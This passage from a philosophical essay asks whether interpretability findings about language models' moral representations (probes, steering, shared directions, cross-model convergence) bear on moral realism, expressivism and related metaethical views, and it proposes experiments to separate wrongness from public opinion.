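- *Moral reflection* is the capacity to examine its own moral framework and revise it when it finds inconsistencies. A military drone that learns from rewards in simulated combat to spare medics has changed its behaviour without revising any framework.

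Lu defines all three by what the system can do and leaves open whether stronger notions, such as moral responsibility, require consciousness. Lu thinks current language models don't meet this standard, because they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next token and refuse harmful requests under constraints that people imposed. Lu compares them with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 using massive search and human-designed evaluation rules. Observers did not credit Deep Blue with understanding chess, but they were more willing to credit AlphaGo with understanding Go because it learned strategies that professional players later studied. An AI system might earn similar credit if it developed moral principles that its training didn't supply and that people could learn from.

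Lu's verdict on current models is hard to reconcile with the definition. If only capacities matter, predicting tokens can't disqualify a model, just as picking whichever move most improves its chance of winning doesn't disqualify AlphaGo. To test for those capacities, one would have to give a model conflicting cases, ask it for a principle, and see whether it notices where the principle clashes with its other verdicts and revises them consistently. Discounting whatever came from outside also seems too strict, since most people got their morality from parents and teachers who praised and punished them. The comparison with Go has a weakness, though. AlphaGo's strange moves counted as insight because they won games, but we have no similar score for deciding whether a strange moral principle is an insight or a fault in training.

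Having an ethics of one's own takes more than making a moral judgment. A six-year-old who says it was wrong to mock the boy has probably never derived a principle, but she isn't just reporting what her parents think. So a model could fail all of Lu's conditions and still make moral judgments. If a model met them, it would be hard to deny that it made moral judgments, but realists and expressivists would still each claim to explain what those judgments are.

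### Belief-like and attitude-like states

We can ask more modestly what a given state does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes the usual way of telling beliefs from attitudes, by their *direction of fit*. A belief should fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. A thermostat has a rough counterpart of each. When the room cools, its temperature reading drops to match the room, but its setting stays the same and the heating runs until the room matches the setting.

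Researchers could look for a similar difference in the pattern that responds to the mocking, by changing one thing at a time and seeing what changes with it.

| Change | If the pattern represents what people condemn | If it is a belief about the act | If it is an attitude to the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt adds that everyone in this town approves of such mocking | It weakens when the question concerns the town | It stays much the same | It stays much the same |
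| The prompt adds that the child is an actor rehearsing a scene | It weakens | It weakens | It weakens |
| Researchers strengthen the pattern directly | The model predicts more condemnation | The model's description of the act changes, for example in how much the child suffers | The model's advice and choices change while its description of the act stays the same |

The second row shows why sensitivity to facts isn't enough to identify a belief. People's disapproval of the mocking would also fade if they learned that nobody was really upset. The third row is more informative, but the researchers would have to check that the model's factual predictions had stayed the same. A model that starts to predict more suffering may also change its advice, if another part of it steers away from suffering. The table has no separate entry for a belief that the act is *wrong*, as opposed to a belief about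 the child's suffering. On a naturalist view, the third column may already cover that belief. A non-naturalist might expect it to change the advice but not the description of the act, as an attitude would.

Another approach is to classify states by their function. Golub notes that expressivists can still distinguish ordinary beliefs, whose function is to track facts in our surroundings, from moral thoughts, whose function is to guide action. One natural way to assign a function to a pattern in a model is to ask why training kept it. Pretraining keeps whatever improves the prediction of text, so a pattern's function in a base model would be closer to tracking, and the first thing it tracks is what people write. When developers then reward some answers over others, the same pattern may survive or grow because of its effect on what the model does. It could then acquire an action-guiding function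 without any change in its direction. If so, a base model and the assistant built from it could share a moral representation that is belief-like in the base model and partly attitude-like in the assistant.

Chrisman's alternative to Dreier's test is to look at the reasoning around a judgment. On this account, a descriptive claim rests on evidence and supports further conclusions about the world, while a moral claim rests on practical reasons and supports doing something. A researcher could check whether a model that accepts "This would be wrong" then draws conclusions about the world or about what to do. The model will very likely draw both kinds, as people do. Tiefensee objected to Chrisman's test on similar grounds, since a minimalist can say that moral claims also give us knowledge of the world.

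Suppose the results clearly showed that the pattern guides the model's choices and adds nothing to its representation of the facts. Expressivists would welcome this, but so could some realists. Ralph Wedgwood, a realist, holds that a thought is about what is *better* because of its role in regulating preference, in that anyone who has the thought is committed to preferring one thing to another. Dreier has worried that his own test classifies Wedgwood as a quasi-realist. If the pattern instead turned out to be purely belief-like, an expressivist could reply that the model has learned to describe a practice it takes no part in, and that its states are no more moral judgments than an anthropologist's notes are.

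## Evidence from probes and interventions inside models

An anthropologist's notes on what a village condemns and a villager's own moral convictions could cover exactly the same acts. To tell which of the two a model's internal states resemble, researchers first need to know what those states respond to. When a model reads about someone mocking a crying child, its states could be responding to ordinary features such as the child's distress, to people's condemnation of the act, or to the act's wrongness. Researchers have found moral patterns in many models and have become fairly good at ruling out trivial explanations, such as sensitivity to a single word, but none of their studies set out to separate condemnation from wrongness.

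### Directions for moral topics

Yu and colleagues studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the post-trained version of each. They used a version of moral foundations theory with five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they assembled about 200 short scenarios and computed directions that separate that concern from the other four and from breaches of convention. They then ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern.

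In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, the direction helped to pick out posts about the concern, though sometimes only slightly. At the best layer, a randomly chosen post about the concern outscored a comparison post more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So the directions exist before developers reward any answers. Post-training changed them differently in each family of models. It made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, but it weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. It would be odd for a direction's strength to depend on which company did the post-training if that strength reflected how much the concern really matters.

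Steering a model along a direction shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern. Post-training more than tripled this effect in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced it to between a quarter and a half of its original size in the Qwen models.

This design comes closer to isolating ordinary features than either of the other two candidate contents. A care direction separates scenarios about suffering from scenarios about bad manners, for example, though people disapprove of something in both. Some of the sparse features aligned with this direction respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. The Reddit labels record which concern a post raises, and someone can raise a concern about cruelty to defend the accused, so a high score indicates the post's subject but not the verdict.

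Reblitz-Richardson asked whether probes for different moral concerns have anything in common. Six probes, one for each of the five concerns and one for liberty, each learned to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. For two directions of length 1, the product *v · w* is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In the middle and later layers of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the moral probes was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral concepts, built the same way, had an average cosine of 0.013, an angle of about 89 degrees. The moral probes therefore share a component. It appeared early in pretraining. The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly declined.

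Each probe was tested on only 16 sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent. Another language model wrote all the sentences, and all the models studied came from one developer.

A more serious worry is that the shared component may be emotional rather than moral. The non-moral probes were for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic. These have little to do with one another, so their directions were unsurprisingly almost perpendicular. The moral probes all contrasted an emotionally charged sentence with a calm one, and probes for illness, bereavement and house fires might share just as much. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this control is missing, and so doesn't claim that the component is moral rather than emotional. The causal tests were also preliminary, because they lacked a comparison with random directions. This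 design can show that moral sentences share something inside the model, but not which of the three contents it is.

### Pleasantness, agreement and other kinds of value

Researchers cannot simply subtract emotional charge when they test a moral probe. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes a direction for pleasantness, derived from only nine stories. In seven of the 14 language models tested, scores along it correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of pleasantness. The researchers then removed the direction from one model's activations and retrained a classifier to recognise positive and negative sentiment. Its performance fell from 0.909 to 0.907, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so nearly all the information about sentiment was still available elsewhere in the activations. A moral probe that keeps working after someone removes a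 pleasantness direction may therefore still be detecting unpleasantness.

A moral probe can also pick up agreement by accident. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." One direction accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the activations and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. Scores along it also matched the pleasantness of single words (0.96) and the truth of statements about alphabetical order (0.995). When the researchers pushed the model along this direction towards a false answer, it often produced a tidy argument for that answer. For instance, its argument that "ice" comes before "house" in a dictionary relied on the false claim that "i" comes before "h".

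A general signal for "yes" would be enough to explain this result, since all these tasks require the model to choose for or against something. One could also read the result as support for realism, because the model handles moral claims as it handles facts, or for expressivism, because it handles facts as it handles preferences, but neither reading is needed to explain it. A probe trained on whether a model accepts sentences of the form "This is wrong" may have found only the general "yes" signal. Researchers can guard against this by using "This is permissible" for half of the sentences, so that agreement sometimes means approval and sometimes condemnation.

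In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) examined whether models separate moral value from other kinds of value. They described each of 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, in sentences with varying numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B. Of two well-formed sentences, that model gave a negative grammar rating to one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and a nearly perfect rating to one about paying for clean water. Several models also assigned a lower value to a watch when it appeared in a sentence about a crime.

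The researchers built a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions and confirmed that scores along it followed people's ratings of 464 other scenarios. Reversing the model's activations along this direction made its grammar and price ratings more accurate. Further checks suggested that the confusion between morality and price did not come from unpleasantness alone. The effects of the reversal are better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers did not build them in. But the good actions in this set helped people, the bad ones hurt them, and the raters approved and disapproved accordingly, so the design cannot separate harm, condemnation and wrongness from one another, although it can separate moral value from grammar.

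### One pathway for many kinds of judgment

Liga and colleagues tested a possibility that most earlier work had neglected: that a "moral" component might serve judgments of every kind. In each of 14 models, they located the ten attention heads that seemed most specific to moral answers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They then measured what those heads did on new pairs of phrases, including 107 pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. One such pair contrasts verifying a surprising statistic with trusting it.

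The heads were not specific to morality. Their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for the others when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00) and slightly smaller when it didn't (0.90). Disabling them removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better act, whatever the standard. On 400 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions, it removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts. Disabling ten random heads removed at most 3 per cent. Without the cue word, the heads contributed as much when the pair was about winning or losing a village raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question. A single direction computed from non-moral norms also shifted moral verdicts in every model.

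The models represent which standard applies. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they preferred the annotators' category for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. A classifier could also distinguish driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt from driving off without fastening one's own. But in seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for moral words reduced the preference for the better act by only 2 to 11 per cent.

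Expressivists may welcome this result, since a shared pathway for theft, rudeness and bad luck resembles a general attitude for or against things. But it doesn't count against realism, because Moore's property of goodness can belong to outcomes as well as acts, and Enoch doesn't confine his irreducibly normative truths to morality. It is also unclear how much the pathway concerns evaluation rather than evaluative words. When the models had to choose between options labelled A and B, disabling the heads had a larger effect than disabling any random set in only six or seven of the 14 models.

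Liga and colleagues' controls separate moral content from the word "morally" and from other norms, but they don't separate the three candidate contents from one another. The worse act in a moral pair is nearly always more harmful or unfair, and the annotators also judged it worse.

### Probes that follow the test and features without a causal role

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) found that a probe trained on one kind of moral question does not always work on others, as it should if a single scale of good and bad covered everything. The study trained probes on the five parts of ETHICS, which cover duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense, in six models with 4 to 72 billion weights. A probe for duty was right on 67 per cent of virtue questions, but a probe for common sense was right on only 51 per cent of justice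 questions. In three models, answers also varied more when the probes for duty and consequences confidently disagreed.

Later checks by the same researchers undermine most of what one might infer from this. When they reworded the scenarios, the probes' outputs often changed. Steering a model along a probe's direction made it favor option A or option B, but did not make it better at picking the ethical one. Difficult scenarios may have caused both the disagreement between probes and the varying answers. Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer as a sound observation. But each part of ETHICS has its own format, so a probe could fail on another part because it had learned the format. This design does not isolate any of the three contents.

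In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the model 54 moral prompts and used a tool that lists active neurons with automatically written descriptions. About 5 per cent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save five, the most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third among all listed neurons. In a prompt that asked the model to rank moral foundations, and so was full of moral vocabulary, the most active ethics-related neuron ranked 78th.

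These labels and rankings involve no intervention, so they cannot show what the neurons represent or whether the verdicts depend on those neurons. Dasdan and colleagues acknowledge this and note that medical or legal representations may produce the verdict in a medical or legal case. They propose a stricter standard, mechanistic alignment, under which the features that carry ethically relevant information should cause the model's moral conclusions and continue to do so when the wording changes but the moral substance doesn't. Testing this would require interventions, genuine paraphrases, non-moral prompts for comparison, repeated answers and people to check the labels.

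Their standard makes good sense for safety, but a model could meet it without representing wrongness at all. For example, its verdict on a beating could depend on representations of pain and helplessness, which are relevant information. To learn something about metaethics, one would also have to ask whether the model has a state for "this is wrong" that affects its verdicts in a way that its states for harm and for public opinion do not.

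### What research on truth can and cannot lend

Researchers who look for a direction that separates true sentences from false ones have met a similar problem. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that such a probe may instead detect how widely people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would believe. For factual claims, researchers can test the probe on popular falsehoods, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the probe marks them as false, it isn't following popularity. We can label the Great Wall claim correctly because astronomers and astronauts can check it.

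Even when the labels are correct, a direction that works on one kind of task may fail on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model has to recall a fact, and fail when it must reason through several steps. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that truth probes trained on one type of task failed on very different ones, and concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness. A direction for "wrong" found in familiar cases of cruelty could also fail on an unfamiliar act, where the model can't rely on a verdict it has read many times.

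### An experiment with eight kinds of act

A better experiment would use acts on which harm, first reactions and considered judgments come apart. Researchers could collect several hundred acts and measure three things about each. Records or independent raters would establish whether the act hurts anyone. A representative sample of people would give an immediate verdict. Another sample would give theirs after learning the facts, hearing arguments on both sides and waiting a week. The researchers would then select equal numbers of acts of all eight kinds, for example:

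| Possible act | Hurts someone | Majority at first | After reflection | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a crying child | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8 |
| Calling off a wedding the night before | Yes | Wrong | Permissible | 2.3 |
| Buying eggs from hens kept in tiny cages | Yes | Permissible | Wrong | 1.8 |
| Vaccinating a child who cries | Yes | Permissible | Permissible | 1.3 |
| Spying on a neighbour who never finds out | No | Wrong | Wrong | 2.5 |
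| Growing tomatoes in a dead pet's ashes | No | Wrong | Permissible | 2.0 |
| Dropping a promise to a friend who has since died | No | Permissible | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Comforting a crying child | No | Permissible | Permissible | 1.0 |

The placements are guesses that the surveys might well overturn, and it may be hard to find examples of some kinds. To show how the analysis would work, suppose that a direction for "wrong" gives each kind of act the average score in the last column. Mocking scores 1.8 higher than comforting, but those two acts differ in every column, so any of those differences could explain the gap. With all eight kinds, we can divide the gap among the columns. The four kinds that people condemn after reflection average 2.15 and the other four average 1.65, so considered judgment accounts for 0.5. By the same method, the majority's first verdict accounts for 1.0 and harm for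 0.3. This model's scores would mainly follow the majority's first verdict, and to a lesser extent considered judgment, even where the two conflict.

To find the direction, researchers shouldn't train a probe on people's considered judgments, since that would decide in advance what it follows. They could use the model's own answers. For each act they would ask "Is this wrong?" and "Do most people think this is wrong?", replacing "wrong" with "permissible" half the time. The acts that the model itself calls wrong would give one direction, *w*, and the acts that it says most people think wrong would give another, *j*. If the model answered both questions identically for every act, there would be nothing to separate. Otherwise *w* and *j* would probably overlap, and the researchers could subtract the shared part:

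*w*′ = *w* − (*w · j*) *j*

Here *j* has length 1. If *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *j* is (1, 0), then *w*′ is (0, 0.8), the part of the "wrong" direction that is perpendicular to the "judged wrong" direction. The research on sentiment suggests that removing one direction for public opinion may still leave plenty of information about it in other directions.

The researchers would next intervene by steering the model along different directions. If the model represents what is wrong separately from what people think is wrong, steering along *w*′ should change its answers about the first but not the second. Steering along the part of *j* that lies outside *w* should do the reverse, and steering along random directions of the same length should change neither set of answers. The researchers would also check that steering had not changed the model's description of who gets hurt. They would repeat everything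 with fresh wording, with acts too unusual to appear in the training text, and with both base and post-trained models.

The effect might run in one direction only. Strengthening a model's representation of "most people think this is wrong" might make it call an act wrong, while strengthening "this is wrong" might not change what it says about public opinion. That would suggest that the model uses public opinion as evidence of wrongness. This wouldn't count against realism, because people learn objective facts from other people too, including most of their geography, just as they learn much of their morality.

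### How each account would read the results

The table sets out three simple results and what a defender of each account could say about them.

| Account | One pattern answers both questions and follows the majority | A separate "wrong" pattern follows harm | A separate "wrong" pattern follows considered judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | The model has learned opinion, an unreliable sign of wrongness | The model may represent wrongness itself, if wrongness consists in harm | Reflection leads people towards the facts, and the model has learned where it leads |
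| Non-naturalist realism | The model has learned opinion and no more | The model represents what makes acts wrong, which differs from their wrongness | The model has inherited the results of human insight |
| Response-dependence (actual responses) | The model represents wrongness | The model represents a common cause of wrongness | The model represents responses that people don't yet have, which settle nothing |
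| Response-dependence (idealised responses) | The model has a rough guide to wrongness | The model represents something that ideal people would care about | The model comes close to representing wrongness |
| Constructivism | The model has learned verdicts without the reasoning that could justify them | The model represents one thing that acceptable principles must take into account | The model has learned verdicts that survive argument |
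| Expressivism | The model reports other people's attitudes, as an anthropologist does | The model has something like a sensibility that responds to harm | The model has something like the attitudes that people keep after reflection |
| Error theory | The model has learned a popular mistake | The model has learned what provokes the mistake | The model has learned which mistakes survive reflection |

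Every account has a reply available, but some replies are harder to defend than others. If the pattern follows considered judgment, someone who thinks that actual responses settle what is wrong has to say that the model uses the word "wrong" for something else. That is possible, but a little awkward, because the model learned the word from us. A naturalist whose account rests entirely on harm would have trouble explaining a pattern that did not track harm in cases where considered judgment doesn't either.

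Finding a direction for "wrong" separate from the one for "most people think this is wrong" would be the most exciting result and the easiest to overrate. People who write "Most people think this is wrong" often go on to disagree, whereas people who write "This is wrong" are committing themselves to that view. Different words follow the two sentences, so a model has to learn the difference to predict text. All the accounts agree that people both report moral opinions and voice their own, so they all give us reason to expect two patterns in the model.

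Comparison cases would help to show how little the separation proves. The researchers could run the same experiment on "Is this delicious?" and "Do most people find this delicious?" The model would very likely have distinct patterns for these too, and few people would infer that deliciousness is independent of people's tastes. The researchers could also run it on popular misconceptions about astronomy. If the moral patterns behaved more like the astronomical ones, in that telling the model about a change in public opinion barely changed its verdicts, we would have good evidence that people write about morality as though it were independent of opinion. Error theorists have always said that people do this, and quasi-realists claim that they can justifiably do it too.

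The labels are still a problem, because even considered moral judgments are people's judgments. If *w*′ follows them closely, an idealised-response theorist can say that it represents the responses of people at their best, and a realist can say that it represents the wrongness those people are responding to. We could test between these descriptions only with acts that the most careful human judges get wrong, and we have no list of such acts.

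The model's "wrong" pattern might consistently depart from harm, majority opinion and considered judgment over some unexpected class of acts. People would then have to reconsider those acts. If they came to agree with the model's classification, the surveys had not captured what people would judge on full reflection, and the pattern would belong in the last column of the table. If they still disagreed after thinking as carefully as they could, a realist could suspect that everyone but the model was wrong, but non-realists, and probably most realists, would suspect a fault in the training.

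## Evidence from agreement between separately trained models

A fault in training is a natural explanation when one model draws a strange moral line. It is less natural when twenty models from different companies draw the same line, because we would expect unrelated faults to produce different results. This thought leads to a convergence argument for realism:

1. Separately trained models arrive at similar representations of moral matters.
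2. The best explanation is that they are all responding to the same thing.
3. That thing is a set of moral facts which do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

When laboratories with different instruments get the same value for the charge of the electron, we conclude that there is a charge and that they have measured it. Agreement between separately trained models could similarly come from moral facts, but it could also come from what people write about morality, since every model was trained on a great deal of that writing. An argument for realism therefore has to explain why the agreement is evidence of moral facts and not just of what people have written.

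### Comparing two similarity matrices

To compare two models' activations, researchers look at how each model relates the same items. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the two lists of numbers may have different lengths and the fortieth number in one has no particular connection with the fortieth in the other. For every pair of items, they compute a similarity inside one model, often the cosine of the angle between the two items' activations, and collect the results in a similarity matrix. They do the same for the other model and then compare the matrices.

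In this example with invented numbers, each cell gives the similarity in a first model and then in a second.

| | Kicking a dog | Breaking a promise | Comforting a crying child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a crying child | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| Kicking a dog | | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Breaking a promise | | | 0.2 / 0.4 |

We can rank the six pairs from most to least similar. Reading along the rows, the ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 in the first model and 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 in the second. The differences between them are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. Spearman's rank correlation for *n* pairs is then

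ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 36/210 ≈ 0.83

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. The models differ most on mocking and comforting, which are close together in the second model, perhaps because both involve a crying child.

Another measure counts how often an act has the same nearest neighbour in two models. In both models, the nearest neighbour of mocking the child is kicking the dog, and the nearest neighbour of each of the other three acts is mocking the child. Their score is a perfect 1, although the rank correlation is only 0.83. A perfect score isn't very impressive with four acts, because each act has only three possible neighbours and two unrelated models would match a third of the time by chance.

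Neither measure can detect which acts a model rates as wrong. If we multiply every activation in the first model by −1, a direction that gave cruel acts high scores will give them low scores. The angle between any two activations stays the same, however, so the similarity matrix does too. A model that rated cruelty as good and kindness as bad could therefore match an ordinary model perfectly. The convergence argument requires models to give the same verdicts as well as group acts in the same way.

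### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about agreement between models comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The claim was not about morality. Early research on the subject mostly concerned computer vision, Quanta Magazine reports, and the arrival of powerful language models gave Phillip Isola's group at MIT, which produced the paper, a chance to see how far the similarity went. The title refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the things that cast them.

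Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also found that, among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks resembled one another more. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations of captions resembled a vision model's representations of the matching pictures. But the nearest-neighbour score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or simply weak agreement.

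Their mathematical argument describes an idealised world in which every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. A common kind of training then makes the similarity between two items *a* and *b* approach, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

This measure compares how often two items occur together with how often they would by chance. If each appears in 1 per cent of passages and both appear together in 0.1 per cent, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. Because pictures and sentences correspond to the same events in this world, training on either produces the same similarities.

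Moral writing doesn't fit the idealisation. People call thousands of different acts "wrong" and write opposite verdicts on the same act. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information, and mention "I believe in the freedom of speech" as something a picture could hardly convey. Wrongness is hard to convey in a picture too. A camera can record the tears of a child being mocked, but only a naturalist would say that it has recorded part of what the wrongness consists in.

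Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. They estimated this effect by shuffling which picture went with which caption, and corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by nearest neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that models also agree about some of the links that connect the whole set of items, but agree much less about distances.

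Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. The original test used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score dropped from 0.135 to 0.008 when the search for neighbours covered 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car there. In a large one, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

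Agreement on broad moral categories is the least informative, since every account already predicts that models will separate cruelty from kindness. We would learn more from agreement on harder cases, such as calling off a wedding the night before or buying eggs from caged hens, but vision and language models stop agreeing when distinctions are that fine.

### Dragons, warm hands and moral words

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained systems share some structure and ask what follows. They distinguish five hypotheses:

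- *Representational alignment*: representations from different languages, and from text, images, sound and brain recordings, share a common structure.
- *Convergent alignment*: the amount of shared structure is growing.
- *Alignment accuracy*: the shared structure represents the world accurately.
- *Increasing accuracy*: it is becoming more accurate.
- *Platonic representation*: it represents the fundamental structure of reality.

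The first hypothesis could be true even if all the others were false. For example, models might share a structure that has stopped growing, or one that is growing but inaccurate. Ramidi and Scharp defend the first hypothesis, reject the last and take no position on the other three.

Dragons are one of their counterexamples. In a model of English, the word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word for "dragon" lies near the Portuguese words for "serpent" and "monster". Pictures of dragons have similar neighbours. These representations agree even though there are no real dragons for them to describe accurately.

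Felt temperature is another example. If you warm one hand and chill the other, then put both in room-temperature water, the water feels cold to the warm hand and hot to the chilled one. Ramidi and Scharp infer that many of our descriptions are about how we represent things rather than anything objective in them. They include moral words because many philosophers deny that "good" and "ought" are about the world, and many of those who disagree think that moral facts depend on more basic ones.

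They themselves attribute the shared structure to human experience. Things we experience together, such as mountains and trails, appear together in what we write, photograph and record. Models trained on these materials learn the same patterns, whether or not every word in the materials refers to something.

A moral realist does not have to defend the Platonic hypothesis. Facts about money and weather are not fundamental, and a naturalist can say the same of facts about wrongness. But the convergence argument depends on inferring accuracy from shared structure, and the dragon example shows that this inference can fail. Moral words are a less useful example here, because realists and their opponents disagree about whether those words describe anything.

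A realist could answer that models also learn that dragons are fictional, whereas people write about cruelty as though it really were wrong. The realist is right that people write about the two differently, but error theorists accept this too.

### Colour as a control

We can use colour as a test case for whether separately trained models could agree closely about wrongness even if wrongness depends on human responses. Philosophers disagree about whether colours themselves depend on human responses, but how alike two colours look clearly does, since people with red-green colour blindness judge some pairs quite differently from other people.

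*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and language models rate the similarity of 93 colours. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given each colour only as a hex code, the six-character label that web designers use. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with those of people with typical vision.

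In a harder test, the researchers gave an algorithm two similarity matrices without labels, and it had to work out which colour in one corresponded to which in the other. It matched 91.4 per cent of the colours correctly between GPT-4 and people with typical vision, compared with about 1 per cent by guessing. The figure for GPT-3.5 was 11.8 per cent. The algorithm did no better than guessing between GPT-4 and the colour-blind participants. GPT-4 had reproduced in fine detail the responses of the more common kind of observer.

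This is not a clean test of what a model can learn from text, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on images too. A hex code also specifies amounts of red, green and blue light, though distances computed directly from those amounts produced only 5.4 per cent correct matches. *Beyond Color Geometry*, a 2026 overview, describes a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, seemed to come closest to human judgments of colour similarity.

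The evidence from models trained only on text is more mixed. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that these models arrange colour words partly as they are arranged in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances reflect perceived differences. Larger models matched it better. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found only a weak match with CIELAB, with most scores between 0 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages within a single model, the scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7. They concluded that the shared structure mainly reflects how languages name colours, not how colours look.

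These results weaken the convergence argument in two ways. The GPT-4 study found detailed agreement about something that exists only relative to a kind of observer. Loyola and colleagues found that descriptions can agree with one another better than they agree with what they describe. A realist can correctly point out that colour responses have an independent basis in light and surfaces. Moral responses also have an independent basis in things like pain, but a response-dependence theorist can accept this and still deny that wrongness is independent of the responses.

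In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) draws the opposite conclusion about beauty, which many people consider subjective. Rusnak compared one vision model with four others on photographs that people had rated, and found that it agreed with them more about beautiful photographs than about ugly or ambiguous ones. One of the four had learned from images without captions. Rusnak infers that beauty has a realist basis, although human perception and culture help to shape it.

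The lack of captions makes shared text a less likely explanation, but the models still learned from photographs that people chose to take. Popular photographs tend to have a clear subject and good light, which could make them easier for any vision model to represent consistently. Ruling this out would require comparing beautiful and ugly photographs that were equally clear and conventional. Even then, someone who thinks beauty consists in pleasing human observers could expect the same agreement, because human visual preferences depend on regular features of images.

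### What separately trained models share

Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. Models from different companies are not quite identical copies, but a standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra sources. If the errors of any two of *n* sources have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

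*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent sources. Twenty models with *r* = 0.9 are worth about 1.1.

Shared text is the most obvious source of such errors, since most large models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) presented moral scenarios in several languages and found that the same model may judge an act permissible in one language and impermissible in another. Some of these differences may arise because the model understands some languages less well, but they still suggest that its verdicts depend partly on which body of writing it draws on to answer. Models that agree in English may therefore do so partly because they learned from similar English text.

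Companies also use similar architectures and training methods. Nearly all large language models are transformers that learn by predicting tokens. Ramidi and Scharp warn that shared methods may force different data into similar shapes. Reblitz-Richardson found overlapping moral directions in one developer's models, but this doesn't show whether other designs would produce the same overlap.

Post-training is a third common cause of agreement. Developers reward many of the same behaviors, such as helpfulness and polite refusals, and some train their models on answers from other companies' models. If ten assistants condemn the same joke, they may do so because their developers had similar concerns about publicity.

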